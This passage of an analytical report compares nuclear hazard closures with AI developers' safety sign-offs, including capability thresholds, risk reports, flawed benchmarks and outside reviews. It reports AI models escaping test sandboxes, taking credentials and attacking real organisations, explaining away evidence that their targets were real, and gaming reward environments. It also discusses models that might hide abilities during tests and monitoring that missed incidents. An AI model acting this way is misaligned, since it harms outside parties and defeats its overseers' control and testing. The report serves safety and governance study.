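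The NRC added the cost test in 1985. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and a court ruled that the law does not allow the NRC to consider cost when it sets the standard of adequate protection (Environmental Law Reporter, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*). The agency adopted a revised rule in 1988, which the NRC (1998) described a decade later as substantially unchanged. The NRC may still consider cost if it has to choose between several ways for a plant to reach adequate protection.

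Much therefore depends on whether a hazard is a question of adequate protection, a term the backfit rule does not define. Galloway and Mitman both argued that the flood hazard at Oconee was such a question. If the NRC had treated flood protection there as an ordinary improvement, Duke could have contested the value of each extra foot of wall.

The strongest arguments for treating a closure as final concern changes to a plant, and they apply less to requests for information. The NRC must justify formal demands for information, but an analysis costs far less than construction. A sensible regulator would need only a plausible reason to re-examine a closure, and much better evidence to order plant changes. The NRC failed to separate these two steps when it closed the strainer issue in 1985.

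Finality can also make it hard to reverse a decision to remove a requirement. On the wording of the backfit rule, restoring a requirement at a licensed plant would be a backfit, so the NRC would have to pass the cost test or use an exception to undo its own mistake. Under an executive order of May 2025, the agency is revising its regulations wholesale and was told to issue final rules within 18 months. In September 2026 Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the congressional committees that fund the NRC, asked what would make it restore a requirement it had dropped. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), also requests every internal dissent about the changes.

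### Matching the review to the failure

In the table, "partly" means that the result depends on how far back the reviewers go or what they choose to examine.

| Practice | Wrong when made | Promised action missing | Safeguard decayed or removed | Out of date | Dependence on luck or one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification by someone else | No | Yes | Yes, if repeated | No | Low |
| Cross-reference check before deletion | Partly | No | Partly | No | Low, if the links exist |
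| Search for earlier studies | Yes | No | No | Partly | Low if compulsory; otherwise **one curious reviewer** |
| Periodic safety review | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Energy Department's procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Luck**: someone must notice a sign of the problem |
| LIC-208, for natural hazards | Partly | No | No | Yes | Moderate: staff must hear of the new information |
| Look-back review | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | **Luck**: another closure must fail first |
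| Formal dissent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **One persistent person** |

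## What do AI developers sign off, and on what evidence?

AI developers sign off models that they may alter within weeks and replace within months, whereas an inspector at a nuclear plant can go back to a wall that has stood in the same place for decades. Developers are approving what a model might do for outside users or inside the company's own computer systems. Nobody can see that by looking at the model, so the evidence is a set of tests and an argument about what the results mean.

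The developers compared here are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind. Each has published a safety policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

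### What a developer closes

Among other things, AI developers sign off on which capability thresholds a model has reached. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones, which would be CB-2. The CB-2 judgement resembles screening out, because Anthropic did not change the model in order to reach it.

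Once a model has reached a threshold, the developer must decide whether its safeguards are sufficient. These safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) for Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards. The strength of this evidence depends on how thoroughly the testers looked for one.

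The developer also has to decide whether to accept the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its makers did not intend. Anthropic rates the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low and accepts it as a residual risk.

Before testing dangerous abilities, someone also has to approve the sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment where a model can attack things without harming anyone. Anthropic tested its latest model, Mythos 5.2, in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of them could only be solved by escaping. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The result is encouraging about the model, but someone would still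 have to check Anthropic's ordinary test environments to show that they are sealed.

The broadest approval AI developers give is to continue training. In autumn 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January so that it could first improve the protection of its models and its alignment standards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay precautionary and denied that any incident had prompted it. He may extend it if he is not satisfied by January. This is a real hold, but outsiders will find it hard to judge whether Anthropic lifts it for good reasons unless the company says what progress it requires.

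### Who signs

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff write a Risk Report every three to six months on the company's released models and the riskiest ones it uses internally. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, approve the report and decide what it means for development and release. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

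The board and the trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. American defence programmes likewise require more senior signatures for higher risks.

Under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and a board committee can overrule it. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets new laws, but still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test, according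 to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a threshold. A corporate governance body has to accept the case.

The table compares these versions of the three policies. Bold type marks silences.

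| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes board and trust | Chief executive or delegate, on an internal group's advice | A governance body; **no named post** |
| On what tests | Tests of ability and alignment; **no fixed pass mark** | Automated tests, then deeper ones by experts if needed | Early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches the threshold |
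| Outside check | Compulsory in two situations; otherwise an aim | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Optional |
| Does the approval expire? | **No date**, but a new report follows within six months | **No date** | **No date** |
| What obliges a review | A much more capable public model, or a riskier internal one | A change in the model or its use that makes the old reports inapplicable | Faster progress may bring tests forward; **no deadline** |

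Anthropic's triggers for a new risk analysis are the most specific. If it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a new analysis. If it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, it must publish one within 30 days. In each Risk Report, it must also review its decisions since the last report to use such models internally, and discuss whether they still seem reasonable in light of new information. This is a modest look-back review, but unlike the NRC's after Oconee, it does not need a failure to trigger it.

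All these triggers depend on Anthropic's own judgement that a model is "significantly" more capable or riskier. Compulsory outside review also depends on Anthropic's judgement. It applies when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated research, and when the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. The trust can also ask for an outside review at any time.

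Once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures. A weak report would pass this check if staff had written, circulated and signed it on time, much as the Turkish DC-10 would have passed an audit of its papers. Anthropic's promise to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees is a better safeguard, because they may know of facts that contradict the report and can report violations anonymously.

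In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI welcomes the Risk Reports for improving transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### Safe because it cannot

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds. The system might be unable to cause a catastrophe, controls might prevent it from causing one, it might be trustworthy, or credible AI advisers might judge it safe. Developers have relied most on the first, known as the inability argument. It is attractive because it does not require knowing a model's goals or how every user will behave.

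In October 2024, Anthropic changed its policy to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. It made the change because the fixed tests it had previously specified in advance could miss new dangers or be too strict.

The argument is that a well-funded team developing a new biological weapon would normally need one of a few hundred leading specialists. If tests show that the model cannot do that specialist's work, releasing it would not give the team the expertise it lacks.

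Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 by having people work with it for up to 16 hours on research problems, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results from the model's system card. Thirteen of the 16 participants on the virus problem said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without it, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2.

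The blogger agrees with that conclusion but asks what result would have changed it. This is a serious gap, because if nobody names a failing score beforehand, the people judging the results can always point to whatever weakness remains, and the next model will have weaknesses too. Anthropic argues that the science is too young for fixed scores. That may be true, but the company could still publish in advance what kind of result would make it reconsider.

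### What the tests have to get right

The inability argument assumes that the test is a fair substitute for the dangerous task. Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a safer task that requires similar skills. If the real task is easier than the substitute, a model can fail the test and still be dangerous.

Testers must also get the model to perform as well as it can. Anthropic's policy page still includes a 2024 admission that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought this was unlikely to have made it seriously underestimate what its models could do.

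The second technique can make a large difference. Suppose a model completes a task in 5 per cent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

This matters only if the user can tell which attempt worked. That is often easy for a computer attack, but it could take months in a laboratory for a new virus.

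A third assumption is that the model performs as well as it can during testing. A model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which becomes harder to rule out as models get better at noticing tests. Giving the model more help, the usual remedy for a poor result, does not work if the model is concealing what it can do.

The tested version also has to match the one in use. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model, so the test was conservative in that respect. The danger is greater when a developer adds training or tools after the tests, because the model in use may then be more capable than the one tested.

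Finally, the model must be far enough below the threshold that small errors do not matter. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer, but the company admitted in 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer, and it dropped the figure. Without a measured margin, whether a model is "sufficiently far" below the threshold is a matter of opinion.

These assumptions are easiest to defend when a model fails badly. If it can't carry out even the first steps of an attack, it hardly matters whether the testers gave it one attempt or 50. As models approach a threshold, the conclusion depends more on each assumption. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, it acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked.

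### Eight claims

Anthropic had begun preparing a different kind of argument the year before. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the risk that models already in use might act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the assessment covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and any future model within a stated scope. A written scope lets readers tell when the approval stops applying, even though it has no end date.

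By August 2026 the argument had grown to eight claims. The first in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other measures would probably limit the damage. The seventh is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

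Some of the supports for this argument may not be independent, so one flaw could weaken several of them. Anthropic lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, the claims about covert abilities and hidden misalignment would both be weaker, because Anthropic uses tests to support both.

One of the four grounds for thinking hidden misalignment unlikely is experience with earlier Claude models. This evidence is relevant but has the same weakness as the Nimrod's thirty years of flying. A new model may be able to do things its predecessors couldn't, so their record doesn't show how it will behave when it does them.

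In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, attributes the change to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, the company carried the new rating over to Opus 5.5 and referred readers to the August report.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic again started from the existing argument and described what had changed. The new model's stronger covert abilities weakened the first claim, and its progress also weakened parts of the third and fourth. Anthropic left the other five unchanged and judged that the conclusion still held because it had more support than it needed. The blogger thezvi likes this method but worries that Anthropic could keep relying on an argument for too long by dismissing one small change after another.

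His worry is reasonable, since Space Shuttle managers also compared each flight's seal damage with what they had accepted before. Describing only the changes saves work and shows a reviewer where to look, but somebody should periodically review all the changes since the original argument together and ask whether the argument would still persuade a newcomer.

Researchers have not settled what an AI safety case should contain. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still describe the debate as "nascent" and return to how older safety-critical industries use safety cases.

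### Twice as fast

Of AI developers' hazard closures, outsiders have most closely examined Anthropic's claim that it had not crossed its threshold for automated research. The threshold addresses the worry that AI could speed up AI development so much that every other danger arrives before anyone is ready.

Under the current policy a company's models meet the threshold in either of two ways. They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, with AI's own contribution a plausible main reason. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and better methods normally make models the equivalent of 9 times larger each year, doubling the rate would mean

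9 × 9 = 81 times,

rather than 18.

Anthropic has revised this definition twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up the work but other factors slow it down enough that overall progress stays constant. Anyone comparing two Anthropic findings of "below the threshold" therefore has to check which definition was in force each time.

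In spring 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. Anthropic gave METR far more access for the August report. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks going through test scores and training data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

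In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

A few days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and stated that the model did not double its rate of progress. According to thezvi, the estimate behind this statement was 1.88 times, with a 95 per cent range of 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 recalculations came out at 2 or more. The next day, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had determined it met the threshold after all. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

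Both statements can be true, since one is about a particular model and the other is about the company's future. But under the policy, expected progress counts as well as observed progress, so the finding about Mythos 5.2 was not enough to settle the question.

The dispute also shows how much the burden of proof matters. An estimate of 1.88 with a range that extends past 2 does not settle whether progress has doubled. Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to make a case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, which would have been hard with these figures. Under the current wording, the threshold counts as met when Anthropic determines that it is, so it is much easier to reach a closure on uncertain evidence.

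### What outside reviewers can see

METR's reviews are more than a formality, unlike QinetiQ's review of the Nimrod safety case. METR disagreed with Anthropic in public, and during two reviews in early 2026 it examined revised versions of the documents it expected Anthropic to publish.

However, its access has varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could test the report's reasoning but not search the files for a study that contradicted it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

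METR saw much more in its 11-week investigation, but the public version leaves out most of the evidence it found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed this evidence because the details could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern when the hazard is rapid progress itself, but everyone else still has to rely on METR's judgement, much as outsiders have to rely on the NRC's judgement about Oconee without seeing the flood heights.

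The people who write these documents can also see things that outside reviewers do not. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026. In an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that AI companies were not nearly careful enough, and that people needed to look beyond specific rules and new laws and talk about culture.

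### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the clearest duty to reopen an approval. Developers sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Like the US Energy Department's rule for nuclear sites, the code does not make developers wait for proof of danger, but it also does not require them to restrict the model's use first, as the nuclear rule does.

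OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework requires the company to revise a model's report if further training changes the model's abilities or if connecting it to other systems raises the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. For its most capable models, the company must also consider at least every six months whether the report needs an update. The approval stays valid in the meantime.

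California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The act does not require an independent audit. The yearly review covers the framework, so a company can complete the review without re-examining any model it has already approved.

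New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Such a report can prompt a regulator to question a hazard's closure, but only after something has gone wrong.

Legal duties may also cover less than a company's voluntary policy. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for legal purposes. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the compliance framework contains nothing binding on the internal use of models. Amodei answered his criticisms at length and pointed to costly steps the company had taken for safety, including strict limits on biology requests. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

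The state duties may not last. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, and that leaked in October 2026, would override significant parts of state law. thezvi found some of its provisions stronger than those of a rival bill, but was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

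## Which AI evaluations and sign-offs have already been reopened?

Most rules that require AI developers to revisit an approval are new, but developers and testers have already withdrawn several approvals. In most known cases, the evidence behind the approval was faulty. For example, a benchmark had wrong answers or a test environment was not sealed. Companies have less often reversed a decision to train or release a model.

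### A coding test that passed inspection

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models. In SWE-bench, each problem comes from a real bug report on open-source software, and a model has to fix the bug without seeing the tests used to check the fix. OpenAI used SWE-bench as part of its evidence on whether a model could act autonomously, one of the dangers its Preparedness Framework covers.

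Some SWE-bench problems were nearly impossible to solve for reasons unrelated to skill, so the benchmark understated models' ability. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers screened 1,699 of the problems, with three people checking each. OpenAI discarded any problem in which at least one of the three found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3 per cent. In August 2024 it published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

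Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using the set. Scores had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so the company picked out 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some tests accepted only repairs that used a function name the problem had never mentioned, and others checked for repairs the problem had not asked for.

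The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a good model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 problems, so the share of the whole set is at least

82 ÷ 500 = 16.4 per cent.

A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84 per cent, so the best models' scores had almost no room left to rise.

Models had also seen some of the answers. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of certain problems or their official fixes, because this public material ends up in training data. Leaked answers raise a score and overly strict tests lower it, but the two errors may not cancel out. The strict tests are the more dangerous error for the inability argument because they make the model look less capable than it is.

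The tests were faulty from the start, so the 2024 approval was wrong when made, even though the reviewers had been careful. At the time, GPT-4o solved only 33.2 per cent of the set, so the reviewers could infer little about a problem from a model's failure to solve it. By 2026, reviewers had reason to suspect that a problem was faulty if a strong model kept failing it. OpenAI has less excuse for the leaked answers. It warned in its 2024 announcement that models trained on internet text had probably seen the problems, but it set no date or score that would prompt a new check.

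### The replacement lasted less than five months

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

The two objections to SWE-bench Verified were leaked answers and faulty tests. Before recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI checked it for leaked answers and found fewer than in SWE-bench Verified. It had not yet audited SWE-bench Pro's tests in the same way, although it had just found faulty ones in a benchmark built by a similar method.

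For the later audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher who read the results judged 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken. The two reviews support each other only on the flagged tasks, because neither covered the remaining 445. The audit could therefore have missed faults in tasks the filter did not flag.

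The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3 per cent. If 30 per cent of the tasks rejected every correct repair, no model could have scored above 70 per cent, so models must have been passing some of the broken tasks. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete repairs. The engineers considered this the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark.

In the same article, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. But neither announcement mentions a release decision that OpenAI re-examined after learning that the scores were unreliable. Those decisions might have stood anyway, because OpenAI treated SWE-bench as one of several tests of autonomy, but nobody can know without re-examining them.

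### Errors in the answer key

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, developed with funding from OpenAI. When it released the benchmark in November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that 7 per cent of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI published a corrected version on 12 June. The table uses the counts in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

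| Part of the benchmark | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final figure may include less serious errors than the original estimate did. But even the fatal errors flagged in May were nearly five times that estimate, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid.

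Epoch keeps all but 12 of the problems private so that the answers do not leak into training data, as SWE-bench's did. This also prevents outside mathematicians from checking the answer key. OpenAI, whose models are tested on the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it, so it is among the few that could have found mistakes.

### A flaw that mattered more as models improved

METR's best-known measurement is the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the results:

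chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Until 3 March 2026 the calculation included a penalty on steep curves, which METR (2026) describes as a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, and a flatter curve falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length, so the model's time horizon came out too long. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on earlier ones. The flaw had been in the method all along and became important only when models improved, so a closure can go wrong without anyone changing it.

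METR published its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February and corrected it 11 days later, according to the log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR does not say who noticed the mistake. It considered whether there might be others and tried several alternative calculations. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a bigger change than the mistake had caused. METR treats this as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate, not as a second error. The corrected figure therefore still needs a wide margin for error.

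### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to OpenAI's technical report.

On 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day the company had found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The earliest dated from April. In the most serious one, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data.

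Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and believed this was true, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Either company could have found the open connection by checking before testing began. The Nimrod project team and QinetiQ had been equally unclear about who was checking what.

The incidents took place in only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts at the time, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Suppose that it had read a random 10 per cent. The chance of including at least one of the six would have been

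1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 per cent,

and with a 1 per cent sample it would have been about 6 per cent. Checking the network settings of each environment would have been cheaper and more reliable, because one wrong setting affects every run that uses it.

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a fair criticism of the monitoring then in place, which had missed them for about three months. But once staff searched the records, they found the incidents within a day. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so the incidents might have remained unknown without that search.

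Anthropic had also just completed much of a large security programme. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. The company now says the programme overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. The teams may still have met every criterion, because the gap was in what the programme covered.

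### The explanation changed within a month

On 30 July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidentally open connection could not explain its actions.

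By 31 August, Anthropic had identified two alignment problems in addition to the operational one. The models had probably explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test with a deliberately misconfigured environment and no permitted solution.

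If Anthropic had only sealed the environments in July, its response would have been as narrow as just replacing the missing cover at Oconee. The connection needed closing, but the approvals of the models' behaviour also deserved review.

### Training tasks that reviewers had passed

In reinforcement learning, a model practises in artificial environments and receives rewards for completing tasks. If it can earn the reward by cheating, training may teach it to cheat. By spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were building these environments faster than its review system could check them. In April the company froze all changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments then in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It reinstated those environments only after they were fixed.

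Automated monitors had correctly flagged some of the flawed environments, but reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the flaws remained. Anthropic does not say how often this happened. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

To see how much such flaws can matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In cybersecurity simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. No other model that Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. Flawed environments would make up a smaller share of ordinary training, so the experiment cannot show how much harm they do there. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the real incidents but has not established this.

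A longer lapse affected Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons. Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers in May 2025, but they did not run on contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The danger was limited because contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but anyone who relied on the statement that the models had these safeguards would have been wrong about 133 million conversations. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in its August 2026 Risk Report.

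### OpenAI restarted training and stopped again

Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI, reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in other training and testing of its most capable models, and in their use with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press connected this wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, so it may have had more than one cause.

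The September incident did much less harm than the July attack, but it showed that agents could still reach systems they should not reach. Whether it was the same hazard returning depends on why OpenAI restarted. If OpenAI trusted its new controls to keep agents away from outside systems, the same hazard came back by another route. If it expected to catch any escape quickly, the incident partly supports its decision, because OpenAI did stop the run.

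OpenAI also refused a sign-off that autumn. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters, it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. The decision is evidence that an unfavourable test can stop a planned launch, although the engineers who worried about Challenger's seals could not stop theirs. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because companies have few reasons to announce a model that they decided not to release.

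### Cars that outsiders can watch

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, can investigate self-driving and driver-assistance systems without waiting for their makers to report a fault. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to update Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, so that it would do more to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. Because some cars had crashed after receiving the update, it immediately opened a new investigation into the same hazard to examine whether the update worked.

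It is less clear whether an old hazard returned in the case of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. In July 2025 NHTSA closed an investigation into cars that had hit gates, chains and similar obstacles, after Waymo had recalled its software. In October it opened a new one because a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus. Better detection of gates has nothing to do with school buses, which suggests a new hazard. But the earlier investigation also covered cars that appeared to disobey traffic controls, and the school bus incident looks more like a return of that problem.

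Who finds the faults depends partly on who can watch the system. Anyone in the street can film a car passing a school bus, but the public cannot watch a model in a test environment.

### Who found the faults

The last column shows the time from the approval, publication or incident to the discovery or correction of the fault, as far as the dates are known.

| What people had accepted | What prompted a new look | Who found the fault | Time |
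|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Progress on it had slowed | OpenAI | 18 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | Faults in its predecessor | OpenAI | Under 5 months |
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review | Epoch AI | About 18 months |
| METR's calculation | Unknown | Unknown | 11 days for the newest figures |
| OpenAI's sealed test | The attack itself | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days |
| Anthropic's sealed tests | OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic | About 3 months |
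| Tesla's update | Later crashes | NHTSA | About 4 months |

Apart from the Tesla case, organisations mostly found the faults in their own work and published them. That is to their credit, but it does not show that they find most of their faults, because outsiders seldom have the access to find the ones they miss. A company that never reviews its old tests contributes no cases to the table. Anthropic accounts for so many of the incidents described here partly because it searched 141,006 runs and published what it found. The number of incidents is not evidence that its tests were worse than those of companies that did not look.

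The delays are short compared with the 13 years between the closure at Oconee and the NRC's discovery of the faulty failure rate. One reason may be that software leaves detailed records, which AI tools can now search. But SWE-bench Verified appeared only in 2024, so none of its faults could have stayed hidden for ten years. The table also leaves out undiscovered faults.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate, because there are so few cases and no count of the approvals that held. But the cases do give reason to doubt confident claims. SWE-bench Verified was unsound even though three reviewers checked each problem and a strict rule excluded doubtful ones. Two companies both believed a test was sealed when it was not. Anthropic's count of models that had reached real organisations during these tests was zero on 22 July 2026, the day before its look-back began.

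## How should an AI closeout be written so that it is reopened in time?

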